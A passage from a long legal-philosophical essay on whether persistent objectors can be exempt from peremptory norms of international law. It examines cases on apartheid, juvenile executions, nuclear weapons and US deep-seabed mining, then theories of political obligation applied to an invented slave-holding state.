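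The argument from duties owed to all extends more easily to human rights, because the International Court of Justice has included basic human rights among the obligations owed to the international community as a whole. The argument from general principles also extends more easily, at least to rights that national legal systems widely protect, such as a fair hearing. But these two arguments are the weakest explanations of why the exception should exist for peremptory norms, so a lawyer can accept conclusion 14 and reject Lau's proposal without contradiction.

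Lau argues separately that the persistent objector rule has two main functions, preserving a role for states' consent and letting states foresee their obligations, and that restricting the rule for human rights would not unduly harm either. He seems right about foreseeability, since a government that knows no objection will exempt it can predict its duties quite well. His proposal would only slightly reduce the role of consent in the system as a whole, which already binds states that stayed silent or did not yet exist when a rule formed, but it would greatly reduce that role for the few governments that objected.

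The first of two remaining difficulties is that objectors to human rights norms would have more reason to stop those norms from becoming custom at all if they could never be exempt. Objectors to peremptory norms have the same incentive, but a very large majority of states already supports those norms by the time the exemption ends.

Lau's proposal also needs a limit on which norms count as human rights norms. Peremptory norms must pass a demanding test of acceptance, whereas a human rights norm qualifies by its subject, and governments can describe many subjects in the language of rights. For instance, in the dispute over nationalised companies, the countries that demanded full compensation could have said they were defending the human right to property. If their demand had become custom, the newly independent states that objected would then have lost any protection from the persistent objector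 rule. This does not show that every human rights objector deserves an exemption. Lepard's approach, which weighs respect for the objector against the values a rule serves, would let a court distinguish between torture and compensation, but it would also make the outcome much harder to predict.

### What a voluntarist can accept

A consistent voluntarist must reject the argument from universality, because it implies that a state is bound whatever it has said. They must also reject the argument from duties owed to all, because voluntarists hold that a state cannot owe the community a duty it never accepted. A voluntarist would also reject the argument from the burden of proof. The judges in *Lotus* refused to presume restrictions on the independence of states, and on that view a claimant must prove that Maravia accepted the ban.

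For a voluntarist, the argument from derogation works only against a state that accepted both the norm and its peremptory rank, and so cannot contract out later. Maravia accepted neither. The 11 states in the earlier example did not accept the peremptory rank either, so a consistent voluntarist would let them agree on exceptions among themselves. This conflicts with conclusion 7 as well as conclusion 14, because a very large majority could not then make a norm peremptory for the rest.

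The argument from general principles is slightly stronger. If Maravia's own courts and legislature have long treated torture as a crime, its government can hardly claim that the principle is foreign to it. But a state may forbid something at home without agreeing to answer to other states for it, so a strict voluntarist would probably find this argument insufficient.

Of the five arguments, a consistent voluntarist can accept only consent to the category, in Schücking's version, as it stands. On this argument, a persistent objector that joined the Vienna Convention is bound if it understood Article 53 to rule out exemptions from peremptory norms as well as conflicting treaties, but a state that has always rejected the category is not bound. The abstract of Green's *The Persistent Objector Rule in International Law* (2016) describes the rule as an "escape hatch" from custom that may exist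 to preserve the idea of consent. A consistent voluntarist has to let such a state use the rule even against the ban on genocide.

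## Disputes in which the exception has been tested

No government is known to have claimed an exemption from the ban on genocide as a persistent objector. States have come closer to testing the exception in disputes over apartheid, the execution of young offenders, nuclear weapons and seabed mining. The dispute over young offenders is the only one of these in which an international body answered an objector by ruling that the norm was peremptory.

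### South Africa and apartheid

The National Party won South Africa's election in 1948 and began passing apartheid laws, which separated the population by race. That December, South Africa abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Assembly put apartheid on its agenda in 1952, and for decades South African delegates objected that the UN Charter barred the organisation from interfering in a state's domestic affairs.

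South Africa objected early, openly and often. In 1948 many American states still segregated by law and European governments ruled colonies along racial lines, so it would be hard to show that a customary ban already existed. But South Africa mostly argued that the United Nations had no right to discuss its policy, and a government can say that while accepting that a rule forbids the policy. It also made at least one statement that seriously contradicted its objection. In October 1974, when other states were trying to expel South Africa from the United Nations, its ambassador Pik Botha told the Security Council that nobody could defend discrimination based solely on skin colour. According to Green, one explicit statement like that can defeat a claim to be a persistent objector.

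Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa at the International Court of Justice over its rule of South West Africa, now Namibia. They argued that international law had come to forbid official racial discrimination. South Africa replied that no such norm existed and that apartheid, which it called "separate development", served the welfare of all the inhabitants. In 1966 the court dismissed the case on its president's casting vote because it found that the claimants had no legal interest of their own in it.

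Judge Kotaro Tanaka addressed the norm in his dissent. He wrote that a few dissenting states could not stop a custom from forming, since each would otherwise have a veto, and that general principles of law bind even states that deny them. He also placed the protection of human rights within *jus cogens*. One could derive the exception from these points, but Tanaka was in the minority and wrote three years before states adopted Article 53.

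The Court relied on the UN Charter when it did rule on apartheid, in its 1971 *Namibia* opinion. As a founding member of the United Nations, South Africa had pledged to respect human rights regardless of race, and the Court called apartheid in Namibia a flagrant violation of the Charter's purposes and principles. Persistent objection does not release a state from a treaty it has joined, so South Africa's claim would have failed even if the ban on apartheid had been ordinary customary law.

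No other state accepted South Africa's position, but that cannot be the legal reason it failed, because a persistent objector does not need anyone's agreement. States may have refused South Africa an exemption because they saw the ban as a special kind of norm. In 1961 a British delegate called apartheid so exceptional as to be in a class of its own, and Britain stopped treating it as a purely domestic matter. But the delegate was describing how grave apartheid was, and did not say that objections to the ban had no effect. In 1962, seven years before the Vienna Convention defined peremptory norms, the General Assembly asked members to break off diplomatic relations with South Africa. Governments could already rely on the Charter and had little need for a theory about objectors. The dispute is consistent with the exception but gives it only weak support.

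### Executions for crimes committed under 18

The United States claimed an exemption much more directly when it defended the death penalty for people who committed murder before turning 18. South Carolina executed James Terry Roach in January 1986 and Texas executed Jay Pinkerton that May, both for crimes committed at 17. Their lawyers had complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States that can issue findings and recommendations but not binding orders.

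In *Roach and Pinkerton* (1987), the Inter-American Commission stated that a customary norm binds a state that has protested against it only if the norm has become peremptory. The petitioners had not argued that the norm they relied on was peremptory. The Commission nevertheless found that members of the Organization of American States recognised a peremptory ban on executing children. It did not find an established customary rule setting the minimum age at 18, and described such a rule as only emerging. It ruled against the United States instead because the country left the minimum age to each American state, so a young offender's life could depend on where he had committed the crime. The Commission considered this arbitrary and unequal.

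The age limit came up again in the case of Michael Domingues, whom Nevada had sentenced to death for two murders he committed in 1993 at the age of 16. When the United States joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it attached a reservation allowing it to execute people for crimes they committed before turning 18. Nevada's supreme court upheld the sentence by three votes to two, relying on the reservation.

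Before the Inter-American Commission, the United States argued that customary law did not ban executing juvenile offenders. It said that treaties bound only their parties, and that other countries had stopped such executions as domestic policy, without believing that international law required it. It added that it had persistently objected in any case, through its treaty reservation, legal briefs and public statements.

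In *Domingues v. United States* (2002), the Inter-American Commission concluded that the ban on executing people for crimes committed under 18 had become customary and then peremptory, so no state could escape it by treaty or by persistently objecting. The Commission based this on two developments. Since 1987, states had adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which contains the ban, and all but the United States and Somalia had ratified it by 2002. Very few countries still carried out such executions.

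The Inter-American Commission also doubted that the United States had objected consistently. Congress had set 18 as the minimum age for the federal death penalty, and the country had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in war, without a reservation to the convention's own minimum age of 18. This evidence of inconsistency is fairly weak. A legislature can set a higher standard for federal crimes without thinking that international law requires it, and the Geneva provision covers people in the hands of a foreign power. In 1987, when the Commission thought the rule was still forming, it had acknowledged American protests. The United States probably met the criteria for a persistent objector, so the norm's peremptory status is decisive.

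The evidence that the norm is peremptory is weak. The Inter-American Commission used largely the same treaties and practice to show that the norm was customary and that it was peremptory, although peremptory status needs evidence of its own. Its best additional evidence is that the Covenant forbids governments to suspend the right to life in an emergency. But suspending a right temporarily, which human rights lawyers also call derogation, differs from contracting out of a norm. Eleven European governments objected to the American reservation, which shows how seriously they took the rule, but they objected mostly because they thought the reservation incompatible with the Covenant, which is a treaty. Twenty years later, the International Law Commission did not include the norm in its list of eight peremptory norms.

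The finding in *Domingues* that the ban on executing people for crimes committed before age 18 was customary law by 2002 is better supported than the finding that it was peremptory. If the ban had been only customary, the United States could have remained exempt as a persistent objector. The ruling is therefore clear authority for the exception, although its application to this ban is doubtful. Anyone who cites it as precedent has to accept that a norm can become peremptory largely because nearly every state has joined a treaty containing it. The Inter-American Commission applied the same reasoning in later cases, including that of Napoleon Beazley, whom Texas had executed in May 2002 for a murder committed at 17.

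The United States did not accept the finding, and Domingues stayed on death row until 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *Roper v. Simmons*. Christopher Simmons had committed a murder in Missouri at 17. The Court held, by five votes to four, that executing him would be a "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the American constitution forbids. Thirty American states already prohibited the death penalty for young offenders, and the majority also relied on research and common experience showing that adolescents are less mature and more easily influenced than adults.

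In *Roper*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that only seven other countries had executed juvenile offenders since 1990, and that all of them had since ended the practice or publicly disowned it. He treated foreign opinion as confirming the Court's conclusion but not controlling it. The decision ended such executions in the United States, but the Court did not decide whether custom bound the country, whether the norm was peremptory, or whether the American objection had ever been valid.

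### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have taken a different approach, preventing a ban on the use of nuclear weapons from becoming custom. In 1961 the General Assembly declared their use contrary to the Charter by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions. In many later votes on the subject, substantial numbers of states continued to vote against or abstain.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Supporters of a ban pointed out that nobody had used one in war since 1945. The nuclear powers answered that they had relied on deterrence throughout, and that they had not used the weapons because the circumstances for doing so had fortunately not arisen. The Court found states deeply divided over whether non-use reflected a legal duty. It concluded that the "still strong adherence to the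 practice of deterrence" was hindering the emergence of a customary rule specifically banning the use of nuclear weapons.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice did not need the persistent objector rule, because opposition from the nuclear powers and the allies they protect was enough to prevent a customary ban on using the weapons from forming. The Court also declined to say whether the principles of humanitarian law were peremptory, because the General Assembly had asked only whether the use of nuclear weapons was lawful.

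In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. On the day it was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they would never join the treaty and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in 2018. The treaty has been in force since January 2021, but it binds only its parties.

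Most of these governments have records that would support an exemption if they ever needed one, but India's is more mixed. Since 1982 it has sponsored General Assembly resolutions calling for a convention to ban the use of nuclear weapons, and it later became a declared nuclear power. This could complicate a claim to be a persistent objector. It matters much less for preventing a customary rule from forming, because India's reliance on deterrence still counts as contrary practice.

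How much weight the nuclear powers' views should carry is disputed. They are the most affected in the sense that a ban would restrict only their arsenals. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen rejected this test in his dissent, arguing that a weapon able to destroy all states specially affects all states. He had the better argument about who bears the consequences, but even if every state's view counted equally, the division among states would have made a customary ban hard to prove in 1996.

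The nuclear powers accept more general limits. In the proceedings, Britain agreed that the ordinary law of armed conflict applied to nuclear weapons, and argued that some uses could comply with it, such as an attack on warships at sea. If the basic rules of that law are peremptory, no nuclear-armed state can escape them by objecting to a separate ban on nuclear weapons.

### Mining the international seabed

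Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of humankind, and no state may appropriate any part of that seabed. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining there under Part XI of the convention. The United States has never joined the convention and claims that mining this seabed is a freedom of the high seas open to every country.

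This disagreement became urgent on 24 April 2025, when President Trump ordered his administration to speed up licences to explore the international seabed and permits to mine it. The order relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, an American statute of 1980. On 21 January 2026, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues both, published new rules that let companies apply for a licence and a permit together. The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, did so the next day, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The subsidiary wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, partly in areas where the parent company's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts with the Authority.

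The Metals Company did not yet have its permit in early November 2026. It expected NOAA to decide on its application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* specifies that this decision concerned certification, which comes before the permit. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's earlier certification of an exploration application from the company, because the agency had not released the relevant documents for public review. The groups rely on American procedural law and do not ask the court to rule on the common heritage principle.

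The US government gave its fullest legal defence at the Authority's Assembly in July 2025. In *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025), its delegate said that Part XI had never been customary law and that the American position had been clear and consistent for over forty years. He cited a 1982 statement calling the seabed regime "purely contractual in character", President Reagan's refusal to sign the convention in 1983, and licences renewed under the 1980 Act. Greenpeace (2025), which campaigns against deep-sea mining, reports that Brazil, France and China immediately criticised the speech.

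The delegate never used the words "persistent objector". He argued mainly that there was no rule to be exempt from, although his description of the American record would also support an exemption. Ríán Derrig, in slides for the Environmental Law Institute, expects the United States to argue this way, with persistent objection as a fallback, and considers the argument weak.

One American argument against a customary rule has some force. Members of the Authority take part in its work because a treaty obliges them to, so their participation is weak evidence of what they think the law requires of non-parties. The delegate also argued that if Part XI were custom, non-parties would have a right to membership, which nobody has ever recognised. This is less persuasive, because custom can ban unilateral mining without including the Authority's rules. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho (2025) makes this distinction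 in *May the United States Unilaterally Conduct or Regulate Activities in the Area* and thinks that at least the ban is certainly customary.

If the rule is customary, the United States is exempt only if its record meets the criteria for persistent objectors. James Kraska, an American law professor, argues that it does. Edwin Egede responds in *2025 Executive Order on Seabed Mining*, where he calls the United States an "inconsistent objector". Egede is a law professor at Cardiff University and a member of the International Seabed Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, but he writes in a personal capacity.

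The contradictions that Egede and Cavalcanti de Mello Filho list are of uneven weight:

- The United States voted for the General Assembly's 1970 declaration that the Area is the common heritage of humankind.
- In the 1980 Act, Congress expressed support for that declaration and expected a future treaty to define the principle.
- The United States signed a 1994 agreement that revised Part XI to meet Western complaints but kept the principle, and it was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998.
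- Presidents Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama asked the Senate to approve the convention or supported joining it.
- In 2016, during negotiations on marine biodiversity, the American delegation said it supported applying the common heritage concept to minerals in the Area, "as is clearly articulated in the Law of the Sea Convention".

The attempts to join the convention are the weakest evidence. A government that asks its senate to approve a treaty is proposing to accept new duties, which suggests that it does not think it already has them. The 1970 vote and the 1980 Act are also ambiguous, because the United States supported a principle whose content states had yet to settle. The Act, as reproduced in Justia's *2017 US Code* (2017), encourages a treaty that "gives legal definition to the principle", but treats mining as a freedom of the high seas in the meantime.

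The 2016 statement is much more damaging. By then the convention had given the principle a legal definition, and the delegation endorsed it in the convention's terms. An American lawyer could reply that the delegation supported the principle only for states that had joined, or that the United States accepts common heritage as an idea and rejects only the duty to obtain the Authority's permission. The second reply plausibly describes American policy since 1980, but the delegation did not make that distinction at the time. A court applying Green's strict view of consistency would probably reject the exemption, at least for the principle itself.

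### Whether common heritage is peremptory

If the common heritage principle were peremptory, a court would not need to examine the American record of objection. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that the principle is peremptory, comparing it to the right of peoples to self-determination and pointing to the wide condemnation of unilateral mining in the 1980s and again in 2025. Egede agrees but chooses not to argue the point because it is so contested. He notes that the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, claimed that the principle was peremptory when it challenged American and other Western mining laws.

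The best textual evidence that the common heritage principle is peremptory is Article 311(6) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, in which the parties agree never to amend the basic principle and never to join an agreement "in derogation thereof". Like the undertaking that Judge Schücking described in 1934, this one binds only the states that gave it. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho himself relies on Article 311(6) only with respect to the parties. The clause's history also weakens the case, because Chile had proposed that the convention declare the principle peremptory, and states settled on Article 311(6) as a compromise.

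The Authority has more than 170 members, and those at its 2026 session unanimously defended its exclusive mandate, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). If these states accepted the principle as peremptory, a majority of that size across every region would easily be large and representative enough. But a state can support the Authority's mandate and still think that an ordinary treaty could one day replace the regime. The International Law Commission also did not include the principle in its 2022 list of peremptory norms.

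Even the first step, showing that the principle is custom, lacks a ruling. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, acknowledged this in the International Seabed Authority's *Consideration of a request for an advisory opinion* (2026). She wrote in June 2026 that no international tribunal had ever explicitly declared the principle customary. She proposed that the Assembly put three questions to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea:

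1. Has the ban on appropriating the Area and its resources become customary law?
2. How far must members of the Authority refuse to recognise claims of sovereignty over the Area or appropriation of its resources?
3. How far must they refuse to recognise rights to minerals that someone has mined outside the convention?

Answers to these questions might have settled less than her supporters hoped. The United States expressly disclaims sovereignty or ownership over the seabed in the 1980 Act, so it could accept a customary ban on sovereign claims and still maintain that its companies may collect the minerals, just as fishing boats take fish from waters that nobody owns. The Chamber would have had to decide whether the ban on appropriating "resources" also covers mined nodules.

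At the Assembly, the Centre for Community & Oceanic Law's *Statement* (2026) also warned that a non-party might claim to be a persistent objector, and that the Chamber could not decide the claim in that state's absence because it depends on the state's record. This is a fair concern about the criteria for persistent objection, but whether a norm is peremptory does not depend on one state's record. Although that question was not among the three draft questions, the Chamber could have answered it without the United States, and a positive answer would have made the American objection irrelevant.

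The Assembly debated the proposal on 30 July. Members including Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Norway and Jamaica called it premature and complained of having too little time to study questions that could affect their obligations. The African Group, Germany, Indonesia, Romania and Greece supported a request in principle but wanted more discussion of the questions, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026* (2026). The Assembly ended its session the next day without making the request. It asked Malta to coordinate a compilation of members' views that would contain no recommendations and would not prejudge whether a request was necessary, according to the Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026* (2026).

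The legal dispute therefore remains open while NOAA processes applications. If a tribunal rules against the United States, it is more likely to rely on inconsistencies in the American record than on a finding that the common heritage principle is peremptory. Governments that want an authoritative ruling on the exception would have a better chance of getting one in a dispute over a norm whose peremptory status is less doubtful.

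### Whether accused states deny the facts instead

When a norm is firmly established as peremptory, accused governments rarely claim to be exempt from it and more often plead an exception within the rule. The International Court of Justice reasoned in paragraph 186 of *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that such a plea confirms the rule even if it fails. The United States had mined Nicaraguan harbours and supported armed rebels, and said it was defending El Salvador and its neighbours from attack. The Court rejected this defence but could still treat it as evidence that the United States accepted the ban on force.

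Three other governments also defended their conduct by disputing the facts, narrowing a definition or claiming a justification, and none said that it had objected to the norm while it was forming. When The Gambia took Myanmar to court in 2019, Aung San Suu Kyi told the judges that The Gambia's account was incomplete and misleading, and she denied any genocidal intent. In 2002, lawyers in the American Justice Department defined torture so narrowly that many brutal interrogation methods fell outside the definition. Russia claimed self-defence when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

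In the four disputes above, governments were more open. South Africa published its race laws, though it described them as a benign policy of separate development. The United States never hid its executions of young offenders, nuclear-armed states announce their deterrence policies, and NOAA publishes its mining rules. Secrecy would have been impractical in most of these cases, but governments also seem more willing to reject a norm openly while its existence or rank is still disputed, and more likely to deny breaking it once almost everyone accepts it.

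The governments' denials are good evidence that the peremptory norms exist, but weak evidence that persistent objectors cannot be exempt from them, because none of these governments had a plausible exemption to claim. Myanmar had joined the Genocide Convention in 1956, the United States had joined the Convention against Torture in 1994, and the United Nations Charter bound Russia. Persistent objection would not have released any of them from those treaties, even if it could exempt a state from a peremptory norm of customary law.

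A proper test of the exception would need a state that met the criteria for persistent objectors and was not bound by any treaty with the same content as the norm. The United States came closest in the dispute over its execution of young offenders. It admitted the facts and expressly claimed an exemption, and it had used a reservation to avoid the treaty rule, though European governments disputed the reservation's validity. But there was serious doubt that the norm was peremptory, so the case is not a clear precedent.

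## What could bind a party that never agreed

The legal arguments for the exception do not settle the case of a state that has always rejected both a norm and the whole category of peremptory norms. A voluntarist will say that such a state has consented to nothing a claimant could cite. Philosophers have long argued about a similar problem, because most people never agreed to obey their government, and some of the philosophers' answers work for states too.

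Corvane is an invented country of 800,000 free citizens and 200,000 slaves who work its salt pans and clean its houses. The free citizens sincerely believe that some people are born to serve. Their government said so at every relevant international meeting while the ban on slavery was forming, and it still does. It has joined no treaty on slavery and has never accepted that peremptory norms exist.

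### Right, obliged and enforceable

Three questions about the ban on slavery can have different answers: whether it is right, whether Corvane has an obligation to obey it, and whether other countries may enforce it against Corvane. Someone who promised to visit a sick friend has an obligation to go, but nobody may force him to. A bystander may restrain a delirious patient who is attacking a nurse, even though the patient is in no condition to have obligations.

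David Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, makes a similar distinction for governments. A state is legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands, and it has authority if its commands create duties.

The question of obligation also covers two kinds of duty. Corvane might have a duty not to keep slaves simply because of what slavery does to people. It might also have a duty to accept someone else's decisions about slavery, such as a court's ruling that inherited debt bondage counts as slavery, or a deadline for ending it. Philosophers who write about political obligation mostly discuss the second kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007) explains that they want to know whether people should obey the law because it is the law, whatever it requires. The duty not to murder is of the first kind, since people have it whether or not the law forbids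 murder.

In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons examines consent, fair play and the natural duty of justice, and finds that none gives most citizens a general duty to obey. He doesn't conclude that people may do as they like. He could consistently deny that Corvane owes obedience to any international body and hold that it must free its slaves.

### Consent that nobody gave aloud

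Defenders of tacit consent argue that people can consent by what they do, including by living in a country. John Locke thought that being in a government's territory was enough. David Hume replied in 1752 that one might as well say a man agrees to obey a ship's captain "though he was carried on board while asleep" and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Simmons accepts that real consent creates obligations, but argues that too few people have given it, openly or tacitly.

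Tacit consent cannot bind Corvane. Its embassies and foreign trade are poor evidence that it accepts a rule it has expressly refused, though they might suggest that it accepts general international rules. Hume's point is also stronger for states than for citizens, since a citizen can sometimes emigrate but Corvane has no other international community to join.

Some governments do not think that silence amounts to accepting a norm as peremptory. In October 2022, Türkiye's delegate told the General Assembly's legal committee that silence or inaction cannot serve as evidence of such acceptance, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee Speakers Debate Draft Texts on Protection of Environment*.

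Other philosophers ask what people would agree to under fair conditions. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it. Few people choosing this way would accept Corvane's system, in which they would have a one-in-five chance of being a slave.

Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Rawls's thought experiment gives a good reason to think slavery unjust, but Corvane never took part in the choice, so it has promised nothing.

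Hypothetical consent may be more useful for the question of enforcement. In *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, Jeremy Waldron (1993) points out that few of us think a hypothetical promise creates a real duty, but we do think hypothetical consent can make an action permissible. For example, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim if she judges that he would have agreed. In Corvane, the slaves' consent matters most. Outsiders who cannot ask them can reasonably assume that people held by force would accept help in getting free. This assumption may permit outsiders to help, but it doesn't explain why Corvane has an obligation.

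### When refusing was itself wrong

David Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, starts from an asymmetry in the usual theory of consent. Nearly everyone agrees that consent is sometimes void, for instance when given at gunpoint, but consent theorists treat a refusal as effective however wrong it was to refuse. Estlund asks why a refusal can't be void too.

Estlund's example is a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. If his refusal freed him from obeying, he would have escaped a duty only because he is despicable. Estlund concludes that the refusal is void and that Joe is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Joe's duty is to obey her, not just to help sensibly, so if she sends him for bandages when it would be slightly wiser to look for water first, he should still get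 the bandages.

The main objection is that the argument doesn't need consent. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ask whether Joe's duty follows directly from whatever made his refusal wrong, such as the passengers' injuries. William Edmundson (2011) adds that Estlund's version of consent has too few of the special virtues of everyday consent to justify political obligation.

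This objection is hard to answer in Corvane's case. If Corvane was wrong to refuse the ban, that was because slavery wrongs the slaves, which is reason enough not to keep them. Estlund's theory adds more on the details of how to end slavery. Suppose a competent and impartial commission offers to oversee emancipation and tells Corvane to begin with the salt pans, when beginning with the households would have been slightly better. If Corvane should have agreed to the commission's oversight, it must follow even that instruction. But then somebody has to judge whether the commission deserved Corvane's agreement.

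Corvane's sincerity makes little difference, because Estlund asks whether a refusal was wrong, not whether the person refusing knew it. Joe would not escape his duty by honestly believing that injured strangers do not matter. An honest mistake may reduce the blame that he or Corvane deserves, but blame is a separate question from whether they are bound.

A void refusal does not automatically permit enforcement. Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals still have force. If someone ought to let another person touch them but refuses, the other person normally still may not touch them. So one could hold that Corvane's refusal doesn't release it from the ban but does count against sending in foreign troops.

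### Taking the benefits

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set out the principle of fair play in 1955. Under this principle, people who benefit when others restrict their freedom by following common rules owe them the same restraint. The duty comes from benefiting, so it does not depend on a promise.

Robert Nozick objected with the example of neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to run it. He thought a resident who had enjoyed some of the programmes but never joined the scheme did not owe it a day's work. Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it. Nobody can refuse public order or national defence, so receiving them doesn't show that a person has accepted them.

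George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, replies that people can be bound without accepting the goods if the goods are indispensable and worth the burdens of providing them, and if both goods and burdens are fairly shared. Simmons thinks this replaces fair play with a duty to help supply essential goods, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* raises the same suspicion.

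Corvane benefits from safe shipping lanes and from the rules that protect its ambassadors. It chose to send those ambassadors, so it has accepted their protection in Simmons's sense and probably owes other countries' ambassadors the same. It is much less clear why accepting such benefits would oblige Corvane to free its slaves. If it did, Corvane could escape the duty by closing its embassies and ports, and the slaves' claim to freedom would depend on Corvane's trade and diplomacy.

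Under fair play, Corvane would also owe its duty to the wrong people. It would owe restraint to the other states that keep the rules, but the people it wrongs are the slaves in its own salt pans. Within Corvane, the principle counts against the masters, because the slaves carry a large share of the burdens and receive few of the benefits, so on Klosko's conditions they owe the system nothing.

### A duty to support just institutions

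Rawls thought that everyone has a natural duty to support and comply with just institutions that "exist and apply to us", even without consenting to them or accepting any benefit. Waldron defends this duty with the case of the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship that French agents bombed in Auckland harbour in 1985, killing a man. French officials were then unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged the agents to lie in court. Those officials had never agreed to support New Zealand's courts and had probably received little benefit from them. Waldron thinks obstructing justice there was wrong because everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere.

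He then has to explain why a New Zealander owes New Zealand more than a French person does. He answers that the country's institutions exist partly to settle New Zealanders' claims against one another fairly. These insiders, as he calls them, must accept the institutions' decisions, while outsiders need only avoid sabotaging the institutions.

Simmons asks how an institution comes to apply to anyone. The Pomona College course notes *Philosophy 33* describe his comparison with an "Institution for the Advancement of Philosophy" that makes a rule, announces that it will administer it, and tells everyone to comply. Nobody would think the announcement had created a duty to comply.

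Waldron requires an institution to be just, to be able to do justice in practice, and to have a better claim to the role than its rivals; an announcement is not enough. Majority support can help establish that claim. In giving it, the majority chooses which institution should do a job that needs doing, so its consent can affect the duties of people who never consented. Even so, Waldron concedes that a defender must eventually simply insist that such an institution can impose itself on people.

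This is more plausible for a court than for the philosophy institute, because people who live together without a court are likely to fight over what each owes the other. But Simmons's question is still a good one wherever people could settle their disputes in several ways.

Waldron writes about states, but his account of majority support fits the International Law Commission's test for peremptory norms well. On this reading, when a very large and representative majority accepts the ban on slavery, it identifies a common version of the ban for everyone to apply, but does not create Corvane's moral duty. Corvane would count as an insider because the ban is meant to settle claims between masters and slaves.

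International courts meet Waldron's conditions less well. The International Court of Justice can generally decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, so it might be unable to hear a case against Corvane.

*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* (2007) criticises Waldron for confusing the natural duty of justice with the duty not to harm others. The confusion, if it is one, matters little for slavery, because Corvane has a duty not to harm people by enslaving them even if no just institution yet exists. It matters more for the court's deadline or its definition of debt bondage, because there Corvane's duty depends on the court's right to decide.

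### The dissenter in Hobbes and Kant

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considered whether a sovereign chosen by majority could bind dissenters. He argued that anyone who voluntarily joined the assembly had tacitly agreed to accept the result. Even a person who never joined, he wrote, must submit or remain "in the condition of war he was in before", in which anyone may destroy him without injustice.

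Hobbes's argument about joining the assembly also relies on tacit consent, and it fails for a country that refused from the beginning. His other argument permits force against Corvane without showing that Corvane has broken any duty. Nothing is unjust in his state of war, because there is no common power to make law. Other countries may attack Corvane, but Corvane may also attack them and treat its captives as it likes.

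Hobbes offers little support to Corvane's masters, though. In chapter 20 he wrote that captives held in chains or prison have no obligation to their captor and may justly escape or kill him. A captive owes obedience only if he promises it in return for his life and physical liberty. Few people today would regard such a promise as binding, since he makes it to avoid death.

Immanuel Kant thought that people who cannot avoid living side by side have a duty to leave the state of nature and join a common legal order. Otherwise, however well they mean, each will act on their own view of what is just. On this view, a dissenter does wrong by refusing to join, and the others may compel him to do so.

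A follower of Simmons could object that a duty to join some legal order doesn't determine which one. Kant's partial answer is that people should join with their neighbours, since they are most likely to come into conflict with them. But he did not extend the right of compulsion to states. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that states should also leave their lawless condition, though others may not force them into a wider legal order, because they already have a lawful constitution at home.

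It is doubtful whether Corvane has a lawful constitution. Its free citizens live under law, but its slaves live under their masters' power and can hold no rights. Kant also thought that every person has an innate right to freedom, which does not depend on any legal order, and that nobody can make a valid contract to become a slave. He would therefore have a reason to condemn Corvane even if it had no neighbours. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he let subjects complain of injustice but not resist it, so a Kantian defending a slave revolt has to say that Corvane was never a legal order for the slaves.

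### Theories made for states

Emer de Vattel, a Swiss jurist and diplomat, applied natural law to states in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He held that a "necessary law of nations" binds every state in conscience. It resembles modern peremptory norms in that states cannot change it by treaty or release one another from it. But because states are free and equal, Vattel generally let each judge for itself what its conscience required, so he would have let other states enforce far fewer duties than they could identify. One of his exceptions allowed a foreign state to help an oppressed people who asked for its help, which is important for Corvane.

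Vattel's view of slavery also gives reason to doubt that conscience can reliably identify the norms. He thought a state could enslave prisoners of war who had personally committed a crime deserving death. Today's ban on slavery has no such exception, so either the necessary law of nations changed, which Vattel said was impossible, or he misread it.

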